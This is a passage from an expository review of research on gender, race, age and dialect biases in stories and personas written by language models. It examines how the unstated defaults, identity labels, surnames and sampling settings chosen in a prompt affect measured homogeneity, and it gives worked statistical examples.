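*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces, "I must go to the river", and asked for up to three more sentences. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the temperature, collected 23,800 stories, and sorted them by the pronouns that referred to the animal. In August 2026, news reports based on this research into talking animals claimed that AI leaves girls out of children's stories. Nield (2026) wrote in the headline of *'Virtually Absent'* that models "practically erase" female characters.

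| Source of the stories | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

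The last row comes from an earlier survey of 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who completed only the river version. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. The models wrote a smaller share of male animals than people did. The larger difference was in the ratio of males to females, which was eleven to one for the models and three to one for people.

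Finkley and colleagues argue that a preference for neutral language erases female characters. They speculate that developers use neutrality to counteract the known gender bias of their models, and the University of Washington's announcement of the study (2026) also describes this as a hypothesis. Neutrality alone can't explain why the models choose "he" more often than "she" when they specify a gender. If neutral words had replaced male and female characters at the same rate, the three-to-one ratio would have stayed the same. The more neutral models also didn't consistently write fewer female characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest.

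The study also shows that models can leave an identity unstated by default. When they did, they nearly always wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice in the collection.

### Defaults that favor other groups

When a prompt states no identity, recent models don't always choose the conventional default, such as a man for "CEO". In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create an American CEO 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. The margin of error is wide with only 30 runs per model, but even for the lowest figure it runs from about 59% to 88%, which excludes an even split.

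Whether this is a bias, and in which direction, depends on the standard of comparison. Women are 33% of American chief executives and about half of the population. Workforce figures suit a simulation of today's companies. For a story about an invented CEO, Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population, because current job figures partly reflect past barriers and discrimination. They also consider giving every category an equal share, but then splitting one category in two would change the target even if the population stayed the same. The census figures in the American and Indian studies are also a choice of standard, although a different standard would be unlikely to eliminate the largest gaps there.

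*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found similar departures for race when it compared the imaginary workers that four models created for 41 occupations with US labor statistics. Hispanic and Asian workers tended to appear too often, and White and Black workers too rarely. For housekeepers, the Hispanic share was about 48 percentage points too high. A model can therefore raise a minority's overall share by concentrating its members in a stereotypical job, and an average across all jobs would make that look like better representation.

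Age has a default as well. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", the models usually wrote about younger adults, and middle-aged protagonists were largely absent. The researchers also located the default with embeddings. If *n* is the embedding of a story with no stated age, and *y* and *o* are the average embeddings of the younger-adult and older-adult stories on the same subject, its lean is

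cos(*n*, *y*) - cos(*n*, *o*).

A positive result means the story is closer to those about younger adults. An average near zero would be ambiguous, since it could come from middle-aged characters or from an even mix of young and old ones. Sojib and colleagues avoided this problem by also having another model estimate each protagonist's age. A weakness in their wording is that they asked for a story about online banking "for an older adult", which a model could take as a description of the reader rather than the character.

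### A nurse at the altar

A smaller experiment directly compared prompts that state no identity with prompts that state one. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a brief, realistic love story about a nurse. In one condition the model wrote freely, and in another it continued from the words "At the altar, the nurse and". Three more conditions extended this opening with "her partner", "his partner" or "their partner". Each condition produced 201 texts. Three other models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was of different sexes or the same sex. The table gives their average scores, where 1 means that every judge answered yes for every story.

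| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The same, with "her partner" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The same, with "his partner" | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| The same, with "their partner" | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The opening that didn't state the nurse's gender led to stories much like those from the opening marked female. Marking the nurse as male also changed the relationships in the stories, raising the score for same-sex couples from 0.03 to 0.20. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made the nurse a woman despite the word "his". One story opens with the nurse and "his partner", but the nurse is a woman called Sarah.

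Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. The phrase "his partner" could also explain the result, since writers may use it for gay couples more often than "his wife" or "his bride". The word "partner" alone doesn't explain it, because "her partner" had no such effect. Running the same openings with an engineer instead of a nurse would help distinguish the two explanations. If "the engineer and his partner" produced just as many same-sex couples, the result would have little to do with nursing.

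With 201 texts, the margin of error around 0.20 is about 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But the estimate covers only one model, one prompt and one wedding scene. Another thousand texts from the same prompt would narrow the margin but wouldn't show whether other models, jobs or scenes give the same result.

When the prompt states no gender, the nurse in the story is nearly always a woman. Comparing "the nurse" with "the nurse and his partner" therefore changes both whether the prompt states a gender and which gender the story is about. Only the comparison with "her partner" comes close to isolating the effect of stating gender.

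### An unstated prompt as a control

The trap is different when the default is a mixture of groups. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stating an identity makes stories more alike, and uses stories from an unstated prompt as the control. Let *w*(*g*) be the share of those stories that feature group *g*, and let *s*(*g*, *h*) be the average similarity between a story about group *g* and a story about group *h*. Two stories drawn at random feature *g* and *h* with probability *w*(*g*)*w*(*h*), so the average similarity of the whole batch is

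*S* = Σ*g* Σ*h* *w*(*g*) *w*(*h*) *s*(*g*, *h*).

Suppose a model writes stories about two groups, and the average similarity is 0.40 between stories about the same group and 0.30 between stories about different groups. The model's portrayal of each group stays the same, and only the share of stories about each group changes.

| Mix of the two groups | Pairs from the same group | Pairs from different groups | Average similarity |
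|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 80% and 20% | 68% | 32% | 0.37 |
| 95% and 5% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.39 |
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

The share of pairs from different groups is the probability of differentiation, calculated for the groups rather than for answers. When all groups have the same internal similarity, as here, the formula reduces to

*S* = *s*(within) - [*s*(within) - *s*(between)] × PD.

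A prompt that states no identity and produces an even mix would score 0.35, while a prompt that states either identity would score 0.40. The researcher might conclude that stating an identity makes stories more uniform, although it does not change how varied the stories about each group are. With a mix of 95% and 5%, the same comparison would show almost no effect. The problem also arises when no prompt states an identity. If a developer retrains a model so that the CEOs in its stories go from 95% men to half men and half women, the stories will look more varied even if those about each gender are the same as before.

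The size of the distortion depends on how much more similar stories about the same group are than stories about different groups. If both are equally similar, the mix of groups has no effect. Names can widen the gap because they strongly affect the encoder's output. Removing names and identity words before encoding should therefore reduce the distortion, but differences in plot will remain.

A more direct remedy is to sort the stories written without a stated identity by group and compare them only within groups. This requires many texts when one group is rare. If only 5% of stories are about the smaller group, a batch of 500 contains 25 of them, and a researcher would need 10,000 stories to get 500 of them. The nurse stories written without a stated identity scored 0.02 for a male nurse, equivalent to three or four men in 201 texts.

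Sorting characters by identity can also make a group look more uniform than it is. A sorter recognizes a Hispanic character by cues such as the name Maria or a childhood in Mexico. A Hispanic character called Sarah, with no mention of family origins, would probably be classified as White or left unclassified. The characters who remain in the Hispanic group have the most conventional cues, and they may resemble each other more than the model's full range of Hispanic characters does. In the American stories of 2023, this group would also contain many struggling students, because Maria usually appeared in that role. Researchers would have to compare characters in the same role to avoid mistaking this pattern for a narrow range of plots.

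Another approach is to rebuild the mixture from stated prompts. If 95% of the nurses are women and 5% are men when the prompt states no gender, a researcher can combine stories from "a female nurse" and "a male nurse" in those proportions and measure the average similarity of the combined batch. In the two-group example, it would be 0.39. If the stories from the unstated prompt scored 0.34, the mix of groups could not explain the difference, and stating the identity would probably have made the stories more alike. This method needs only the proportions, so a few sorting errors matter less. Stories that give no identity, such as the many about animals called "it", have no counterpart among the stated prompts. The researcher can set these aside but should report how many there were. Otherwise, readers would not know when a model that leaves gender blank in 85% of its stories had been judged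 on the other 15%.

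## What changes when the prompt states an identity

Adding a label such as "a Black woman" to a prompt can introduce words and themes that the model associates with the group. It can also make the model's texts more alike. Either effect can occur without the other. Most experiments that state an identity have measured words and themes, so they provide only indirect evidence about homogeneity bias.

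### Words that set a group apart

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic labels with "man", "woman" and "nonbinary person" to make 15 groups. Each model answered each of six prompts 15 times per group, producing 2,700 personas in total.

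The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in one group's personas. They used White people and men as the reference groups, because English speakers usually leave those identities unmarked. Suppose a word appears *a* times among the *A* words written about one group and *b* times among the *B* words written about the reference group. The method compares the odds of the word in the two sets:

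δ = log[(*a* + α) / (*A* + α₀ - *a* - α)] - log[(*b* + α) / (*B* + α₀ - *b* - α)]

*z* = δ / √(1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α)).

Here α is a prior count based on how common the word is in the other texts, and α₀ is the sum of those counts over all words. The prior keeps a rare word from standing out because of one or two chance uses. A word with a *z* above 1.96 is a marked word for the group. For a group defined by both race and gender, the word must exceed that threshold in separate comparisons with White people and with men. If "resilience" appeared 30 times in 10,000 words about Black women and 10 times in 10,000 words about a reference group, *z* would be about 3.0 without the prior, which is above the threshold.

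The marked words for Black women included "resilience", "strength" and "crown" (for hair), while those for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almondshaped". For nonbinary people, they included "gender", "identity" and "norms". None of the leading words was negative in itself. Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still reduce people to a type, such as the strong Black woman who endures any hardship.

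The study also compared the personas with descriptions that Black and White Americans had written for an earlier study. The models' texts contained more words from an existing list of stereotypes than the human ones did. But the models used only the flattering words on the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring variety.

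A count of marked words does not measure within-group diversity. If the personas of one group mentioned twenty different festivals, that group could have more marked words than a group whose personas all mentioned the same festival. The count also grows with the amount of text. A word that appears 12 times in 10,000 words for one group and 10 times in 10,000 words for another has a *z* of about 0.4. With a hundred times as much text and the same rates, *z* rises to 4.3. Counts are therefore comparable only between batches of the same size.

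As a check, the researchers removed explicit references to race and gender from the personas, then trained classifiers to pick out one group's personas from all the others. The average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. Much of this accuracy is possible without telling the groups apart. If the groups are equally large, a classifier that always answers "not this group" is right 93% of the time for 15 groups, 80% for the five racial groups and 67% for the three genders.

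Every prompt in the study stated an identity, including "White" and "man". The results therefore show how the texts differ between stated identities, but not what the model would have written if the prompt had left the identity out.

### A scale for caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, included prompts that state no identity. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments and interview answers, either as one of 14 kinds of person or simply as "a person". The 14 covered race or ethnicity, gender, age and political views. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. On one topic, computers and electronics, the texts for "a person" discussed the topic, while those for "a nonbinary person" concentrated on issues of identity.

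The researchers define a caricature as a text that both sets the persona apart and exaggerates what is typical of it. Their first score, individuation, is a classifier's accuracy in separating the persona's texts from those of "a person". The classifier uses embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was above 50% for every persona, and above 95% in the interviews.

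A high individuation score can come from texts that have moved far from the default, texts that are similar to one another, or both. Suppose the two sets of embeddings differ along a single line, where each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the centers are a distance *d* apart. The best possible accuracy in telling them apart is Φ(*d*/2σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *d* equals σ, the accuracy is 69%. If the spread of both sets is halved and the centers don't move, it rises to 84%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high interview scores to this smaller spread, since the interview answers varied less than the forum comments.

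Their second score, exaggeration, places a text between two poles. One pole represents the topic and comes from what "a person" writes about it. The other represents the persona and comes from what the persona writes when the prompt gives no topic. The researchers find the marked words that distinguish these two sets, average the embeddings of the words at each pole, and subtract one average from the other to get an axis. If *c* is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and this axis, the score is

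(*c* for the persona on the topic - *c* for "a person" on the topic) / (*c* for the persona with no topic - *c* for "a person" on the topic).

The score is 0 if the texts lean no further toward the persona than those of "a person" do, and 1 if they lean as far as the persona's texts with no topic. For example, if the cosines were 0.10 for the persona on the topic, -0.10 for "a person" and 0.30 for the persona with no topic, the score would be 0.5.

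In the forum comments, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and lowest for men and women. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific ones, which suggests that GPT-4 relied on the identity when the prompt gave it little else to write about. The researchers therefore recommend giving specific topics when simulating a group.

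A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When the prompt gave no topic, GPT-4 had a woman praise her new vacuum cleaner, yet women's scores were low. *CoMPosT* describes caricatures as homogeneous narratives, but a high score doesn't establish that the texts are alike. The exaggeration score measures the average position of the texts, so a hundred texts that each score 0.5 get the same result as fifty that score 0 and fifty that score 1. The individuation score mixes position with spread. *CoMPosT* still gives good evidence that stating an identity changed what GPT-4 wrote about.

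### Does naming "White" hide part of the gap?

The 2023 ChatGPT experiment measured diversity directly but stated an identity in every prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the comparison, because a White identity usually goes unmentioned and stating it may have made the portrayals of White people more uniform than usual. Those portrayals were still the most varied, so the researchers suggest that the real gap could be larger than the one they measured.

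This argument considers what naming does to one group, but a gap depends on both. Call the difference in diversity between White and Black portrayals the true gap when the prompt leaves race unstated, and the measured gap when the prompt states it. Call the diversity that a group's portrayals lose when the prompt names the group its loss. Then

true gap - measured gap = White loss - Black loss.

The measured gap is an underestimate only if stating the identity reduces diversity more in White portrayals than in Black portrayals. In the following invented figures, it doesn't.

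| | Race unstated | Race stated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White portrayals | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Black portrayals | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Gap | 0.04 | 0.06 | |

Stating identity in the prompt narrows the White portrayals, as Lee and colleagues expect. But it narrows the Black portrayals more, so the measured gap of 0.06 exceeds the true gap of 0.04. If the Black portrayals had scored 0.62 with identity stated, their score would have fallen by 0.04, and the measured gap of 0.02 would have underestimated the true gap.

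Either case is plausible. The White loss should be larger if writers mention that someone is Black in many ordinary contexts but mention that someone is White mainly when race is the subject. The Black loss could be larger if the word "Black" leads a model to write about adversity. The ChatGPT stories about African Americans often had hardship themes, which fits the second possibility, but the experiment can't show whether the label caused them or ChatGPT would have used them for any character it took to be Black.

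The argument also works with a weaker assumption if the gap is defined by what users encounter. A user who asks for a story about "a man" will often get a White character by default, while a user who wants a Black character usually has to say so. The gap between their stories is the diversity of unstated White portrayals minus that of stated Black portrayals, or 0.70 - 0.58 = 0.12 in the example. This exceeds the measured gap by the diversity that White portrayals lose when race is stated, so the measured gap is an underestimate whenever stating race narrows White portrayals at all. However, this comparison combines the effect of race with the effect of mentioning race, and a developer who wants to reduce the gap would need to know how much each contributes.

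### Four conditions

An experiment could separate the two effects by crossing race with whether the prompt states it. It is difficult to get a model to write about a Black character without labeling the character as Black in the prompt. One solution is to use names to signal race in every condition and add the label in only half of them.

| | Name only | Name and label |
|---|---|---|
| White | "a woman named Emily Walsh" | "a White American woman named Emily Walsh" |
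| Black | "a woman named Lakisha Washington" | "an African American woman named Lakisha Washington" |

Both columns use the same names, so the names' rarity and the age they suggest affect both. Subtracting the second column from the first gives each group's loss, and subtracting the Black loss from the White loss tests the argument. Researchers would need many names per group. They should measure variety among the texts for each name separately, and remove names and labels before encoding the texts.

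This test requires more data than measuring a single gap. If each of the four averages has a standard error of *e*, the gap between two of them has a standard error of about 1.4*e* (√2 times *e*), and the difference between two losses has a standard error of 2*e*. To detect the difference of 0.02 in the example at the usual 5% level, *e* must be about 0.005 or less.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. The first is a label unrelated to race, such as "a left-handed American woman named Emily Walsh". Any extra detail might narrow a model's stories because the model tends to write about whatever the prompt mentions. If "left-handed" reduced variety as much as "White American" did, the loss would have little to do with race. The second is a check that the model assigns each character the race her name is meant to signal. If it treats Lakisha Washington as White, or assigns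 her no race, the name-only condition isn't about Black characters. Researchers could ask the model to describe each character's background in a separate step after it writes the story.

A name also reveals race to some extent, so the name-only condition would not leave identity completely unstated. If names narrow portrayals too, the experiment would understate both losses. Using a prompt with no identity cue and sorting the resulting characters by group would avoid this, but it would miss characters without conventional signs of their group.

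### Names, labels and interviews

Lutz and colleagues ran an experiment that contains four such conditions, with surnames as the less explicit cue, although they designed it to compare styles of prompt. They reviewed 47 papers on simulated people and found two main ways in which the prompts differed. One was how the model took on the role:

- In the direct format, the prompt opens with "You are a Hispanic woman".
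- In the third-person format, it opens with "Think of a Hispanic woman", and the model answers about her.
- In the interview format, an interviewer asks about the person's identity, the prompt supplies the answers, and the model then answers one more question.

The prompts also differed in how they signaled identity. They used an ordinary label ("a Hispanic woman"), a structured label ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Lutz and colleagues combined the three formats with these three cues, wrote each combination in two ways, and applied it to all 15 groups. The five models wrote short social media profiles as well as the self-descriptions, and the researchers collected 100 texts for each version of a prompt. For surnames, they used ten names per group and collected ten texts per name.

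The table shows how two of these choices changed the number of marked words and the semantic diversity (the average distance between the embeddings of a group's texts). Surname figures are relative to ordinary labels, and interview figures are relative to the direct format.

| Model | Marked words, surnames | Marked words, interview | Diversity, surnames | Diversity, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
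| Llama 3.3 70B | -14.2 | -11.6 | +0.068 | +0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -6.2 | -6.1 | +0.021 | +0.041 |
| OLMo 2 32B | -5.6 | -3.7 | +0.034 | +0.030 |
| OLMo 2 7B | -4.5 | -3.5 | +0.036 | +0.018 |
| Gemma 3 27B | -18.9 | -15.3 | +0.068 | +0.006 |

Surnames led to fewer marked words and more diversity in every model. Interviews also reduced marked words in every model, but the increases in diversity for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 were not statistically significant. Structured labels reduced marked words less than surnames did and had almost no effect on diversity. The third-person format made little difference to either measure. Surnames and interviews also reduced the share of texts with specific stereotypes, such as resilience in Black people's self-descriptions or faith in those of Middle Eastern people.

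In four of the five models, replacing an identity label with a surname changed diversity by more than the largest gap between White people and any other racial or ethnic group. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the surname effect was 0.068 and the largest gap was 0.026. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different levels of diversity for the same group because one used "a Hispanic woman" in its prompts and the other used "Ms. Garcia".

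The increase in diversity when prompts give a surname seems to come mostly from variety among responses to the same name, rather than from pooling ten names. When Lutz and colleagues calculated diversity separately for each name and averaged the results, the figures were very similar to the pooled ones. Mixing languages does not explain the increase either, because the models almost always answered these prompts in English.

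The interview results are less reliable for Gemma 3, which often dropped the role and answered as an AI assistant. For some combinations, particularly interviews with nonbinary people, it did so every time. Lutz and colleagues removed these answers, so some of Gemma 3's interview figures are based on fewer texts.

### What the surnames suggest about the gap

If surnames stand in for an unstated identity, these results show that stating race usually narrows portrayals, at least on average across the 15 groups. This supports the first half of Lee and colleagues' argument and makes it likely that the gap users encounter, where White identity is unstated and minority identity is stated, is larger than the gap when both are stated.

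The other half of the argument requires a larger loss for White people, but the evidence leans the other way. Lutz and colleagues measured how much diversity differed between groups by taking its standard deviation across the 15 groups. The standard deviation was smaller with surnames than with labels in all five models, although the reduction was statistically significant only for the two OLMo models. In those two, it fell by 0.007 and 0.010, roughly a third of its value for a social media profile with an ordinary label and the direct format. If differences between groups shrink when the prompt doesn't state race, the usual experiment with labels overstates them.

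This is weak evidence about the gap between Black and White people in particular. A standard deviation across 15 groups has no direction, so it doesn't show which groups moved closer together. It also includes differences between genders, and the titles "Mr.", "Ms." and "Mx." still signaled gender in the surname prompts. A direct test would calculate how much the diversity scores for White and Black people each fall when labels replace surnames, then subtract one loss from the other. Lee and Lai's switch from names to labels offers a similar comparison for one-word answers.

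The surnames may also have changed which people the models wrote about. Most of the ten names for Black people, including Diallo, Mensah and Jeanbaptiste, are West African or Haitian. One model made Mr. Jeanbaptiste a history enthusiast from Paris, even though the prompt placed him in the United States. A batch that mixes Ghanaian, Haitian and French characters could be more varied than one about "a Black man" because it covers more nationalities. That would make the loss of variety from stating that a person is Black look larger than it is.

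Another possibility is that the models mostly ignored the surnames. Lutz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize each group's texts. A classifier that always answered "not this group" would be about 93% accurate here too, although they interpreted accuracies above 90% as a sign that the texts were easy to recognize. For self-descriptions of White men with surnames and interviews, their regression implies an accuracy of 92% to 93% for three of the models, so the texts in that condition may have contained almost no recognizable trace of the group.

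If so, the lower number of marked words is less encouraging, because a model that ignores "Garcia" will write about Ms. Garcia much as it writes about Ms. Olson. A comparison of their descriptions will then show few marked words and little difference in diversity. This may be fine for someone who wants a story about an individual, but it is a failure for a researcher who wants to simulate how a group's members answer a survey.

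The survey results fit this explanation. Lutz and colleagues had the models answer 100 opinion questions as members of eight groups and compared the distributions of answers with those of real Americans. Surnames brought the answers closer to the human ones in only one of the five models, and moved them slightly further away in another. Interviews brought them closer in four. The paper's summary says both improved alignment, but its regressions support that only for interviews. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B also gave more than 99.9% of the probability to a single answer, which leaves almost no room for disagreement within a group, whichever cue the prompt used.

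### Stating a student's race

A prompt can also state the identity of the person the model is addressing. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, gave 600 essays by eighth graders to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) and asked for comments that would help the student revise. One prompt included no information about the student, while others added a sentence such as "The student is White" or "The student is Black / African American". Since the essays stayed the same, any systematic difference in the comments came from the added sentence.

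The comments for Black students more often contained "powerful", "experience" and "our", and sometimes encouraged them to write about leadership or social change. The comments for White students focused more on claims, evidence and unclear sentences. Tan and colleagues then took the 20 words most typical of each minority group's comments, compared with those for White students, and counted them under every prompt. The table gives these words as a share of all words in the comments, excluding common words and words about the essay topics.

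| Typical words for | No race stated | Change when the prompt states that group | Change when the prompt states "White" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 1.04% | +1.87 points | +0.35 points |
| Hispanic students | 1.71% | +2.01 points | +0.31 points |
| Asian students | 2.45% | +1.44 points | +0.32 points |

Stating that a student was White made the models use more of the words typical of comments for Black students, though the effect was only about a fifth as large as when the student was said to be Black. Mentioning any race seems to make a model write somewhat more about identity, which supports the idea that a stated White identity differs from an unstated one. Stating that a student was male, however, reduced the use of words typical of comments for girls.

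If diversity followed the same pattern, naming a race would reduce the diversity of Black portrayals more than that of White ones, as in the example where the measured gap is too large. But this experiment measured word choice, and its word lists make a larger effect for Black students more likely. The researchers chose words that were more common in comments for Black students than for White students, so the list leaves out anything the word "White" added on its own. A fairer comparison would use half of the essays to find the words that each label adds relative to the prompt with no race, then count those words in the other half. Researchers could also measure diversity directly by collecting many model comments per essay under each prompt and measuring how much they vary.

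Names had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. Tan and colleagues replaced the stated race with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily and found only some of the same changes in wording. This agrees with the results for surnames, although the two experiments used different tasks.

The word lists also depended heavily on the assignment. For racial and gender labels, only 24% to 38% of the leading words were the same for an essay about community service and one about a rock formation on Mars. Many of the other words were near-synonyms, but the low overlap is a reason not to assume that any one list shows how a model portrays a group across topics.

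### Dialect and slang

Dialect is another way to signal identity without stating it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts included the introduction "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". Other prompts had no introduction and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

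The researchers measured how closely each answer matched the original Wikipedia text, using BERTScore, and how negatively it portrayed its subject. When users stated their identity, the answers for Black and Singaporean users matched slightly less closely than those for White users, with a difference of less than 0.01 in BERTScore. Writing in dialect reduced this gap for Black users and reversed it for Singaporean users. Answers to prompts in dialect were slightly more negative. Gemma 3 failed to complete the task more often when users said they were Black than when they wrote in dialect.

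These results don't measure within-group diversity, because each model gave only one answer to each combination of sentence opening and user profile. If the models had answered each prompt a hundred times, the same design could have shown whether stating an identity made the answers more alike.

The comparison between stated identity and dialect also changes several things at once. The introductions mention gender and a job, but the dialect prompts mention neither. Each dialect appears in only one instruction sentence, which the researchers wrote with the help of a language model. A difference in outputs might therefore come from the job, the informal tone, or the wording of that sentence. An introduction that mentions only the job, and twenty versions of each dialect sentence, would help separate these effects.

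Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, isolated the effect of labels more cleanly. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as "doekoe" for money. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words and asked them to choose between two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas, for each word. In some versions of the prompt, they labelled which words were Straattaal and which name suggested a migration background, while in others they left the models to infer this.

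The score is the number of stereotypical choices minus the number of opposite choices, divided by the total, so it runs from -1 to 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3 30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the labels raised the score by 0.36 on average, so another 18% of the choices were stereotypical. Oldenhof and colleagues note that Bui and colleagues found a similar effect with German dialects in 2025.

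Forty Dutch speakers did a shorter version of the task, and the labels had no effect on their choices. But the participants already scored 0.84 on average, and in 100 of 160 attempts they matched every word with the stereotypical name. Their average could have risen by at most 0.16, which is less than the models' increase, so the result doesn't show that labels influence models more than people. A harder task, with less familiar words or less obvious names, would leave room for labels to affect people's scores too.

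The experiment shows that stating a category can strengthen an association, but it does not measure homogeneity bias. A model with a score of 1 would give Mohamed every Straattaal word and Thomas every standard Dutch word. Its choices would be completely predictable for both names, so neither group would appear more uniform than the other. To find a difference in diversity, the researchers would have to let the models choose words freely for each name, with and without the labels, and compare how much each name's words varied between runs.

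## Whether newer models or sampling settings change the result

Most later models tested, up to those of early 2025, also portray members of some groups as more alike than members of others, but the gap varies in size and sometimes reverses. Lee and Jeon (2025) made the widest comparison in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*. They first studied four models that write about pictures. In a revised version, they turned to six text models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and used 200 story templates to get texts about Black and White men and women.

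Texts about Black people were more alike than texts about White people in five of the six models, with coefficients from 0.013 to 0.042. In the sixth, the coefficient was -0.010. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men in five of the six. The group described accounted for only a small share of the variation in similarity.

Five out of six is weak evidence by itself, because six tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads about 11% of the time. The models also aren't independent trials, since they were tested with the same templates and probably trained on much of the same text.

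The results are also hard to compare with the gap of 0.33 for ChatGPT in 2023, because the ChatGPT experiment compared only texts written from the same prompt. This analysis used 79,600 pairs of texts, which is what four groups of 200 texts produce at 19,900 pairs each. Each model must therefore have written one text per template for each group, so every pair compares two different scenarios.

### Stories about faces

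Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so a researcher can signal race and gender with a face instead of stating them in the text. Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, used faces to compare people within one racial group. They chose two computer-generated pictures of each of ten men and ten women, one with more typically Black features than the other. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 11B each wrote 50 fifty-word stories per picture.

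Stories about the more typically Black faces were more alike by 0.044 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini, 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.080 for Llama 3.2. With GPT-4 Turbo, the effect was about the same for men and women. With the other two models, it came entirely from the women, at roughly 0.1 for GPT-4o mini and 0.2 for Llama 3.2. (The paper's discussion names GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o mini here, but the tables are clear.)

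The reported standard errors are again too small, because the regression treats every pair of stories as independent. Each group has 500 stories, so the true errors could be about 22 times larger, or 0.06 to 0.08. Only GPT-4 Turbo's effect would then be distinguishable from chance. *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used real faces and found no significant link between typically Black features and uniform stories. Other differences between real faces could hide a small effect, but the disagreement is a reason to treat the racial result as unconfirmed.

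The gap between Black women and Black men was larger. Stories about the women were more alike by 0.63 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini and 0.40 for Llama 3.2. For GPT-4 Turbo, the table of gender results mistakenly repeats an earlier column, but another regression in the paper implies a gap of about 0.23.

Names may account for part of this. Among the paper's sample stories, five of the six in the three most similar pairs are about a woman called Maya. The researchers scored similarity with all-mpnet-base-v2, which Manchanda and Shivaswamy found sensitive to names, and the paper doesn't mention removing names first. Repeated use of one name for women could therefore have widened the gap.

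### Temperature and top-p

One possible remedy for overly uniform stories about a group is to make the model's word choices more random. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, tried this with two settings. Despite the title, the model was GPT-4o mini.

The two settings were temperature and top-p. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. A top-p of 0.8 removes the third token and raises the other two to 73% and 27%, while a top-p of 0.6 leaves only the first.

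Lee used pictures of 15 men and 15 women, each in a Black and a White version, and collected 50 stories per picture at every setting. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more alike the stories were for Black people than for White people, and for women than for men.

| Setting | Black compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
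| Temperature 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | -0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
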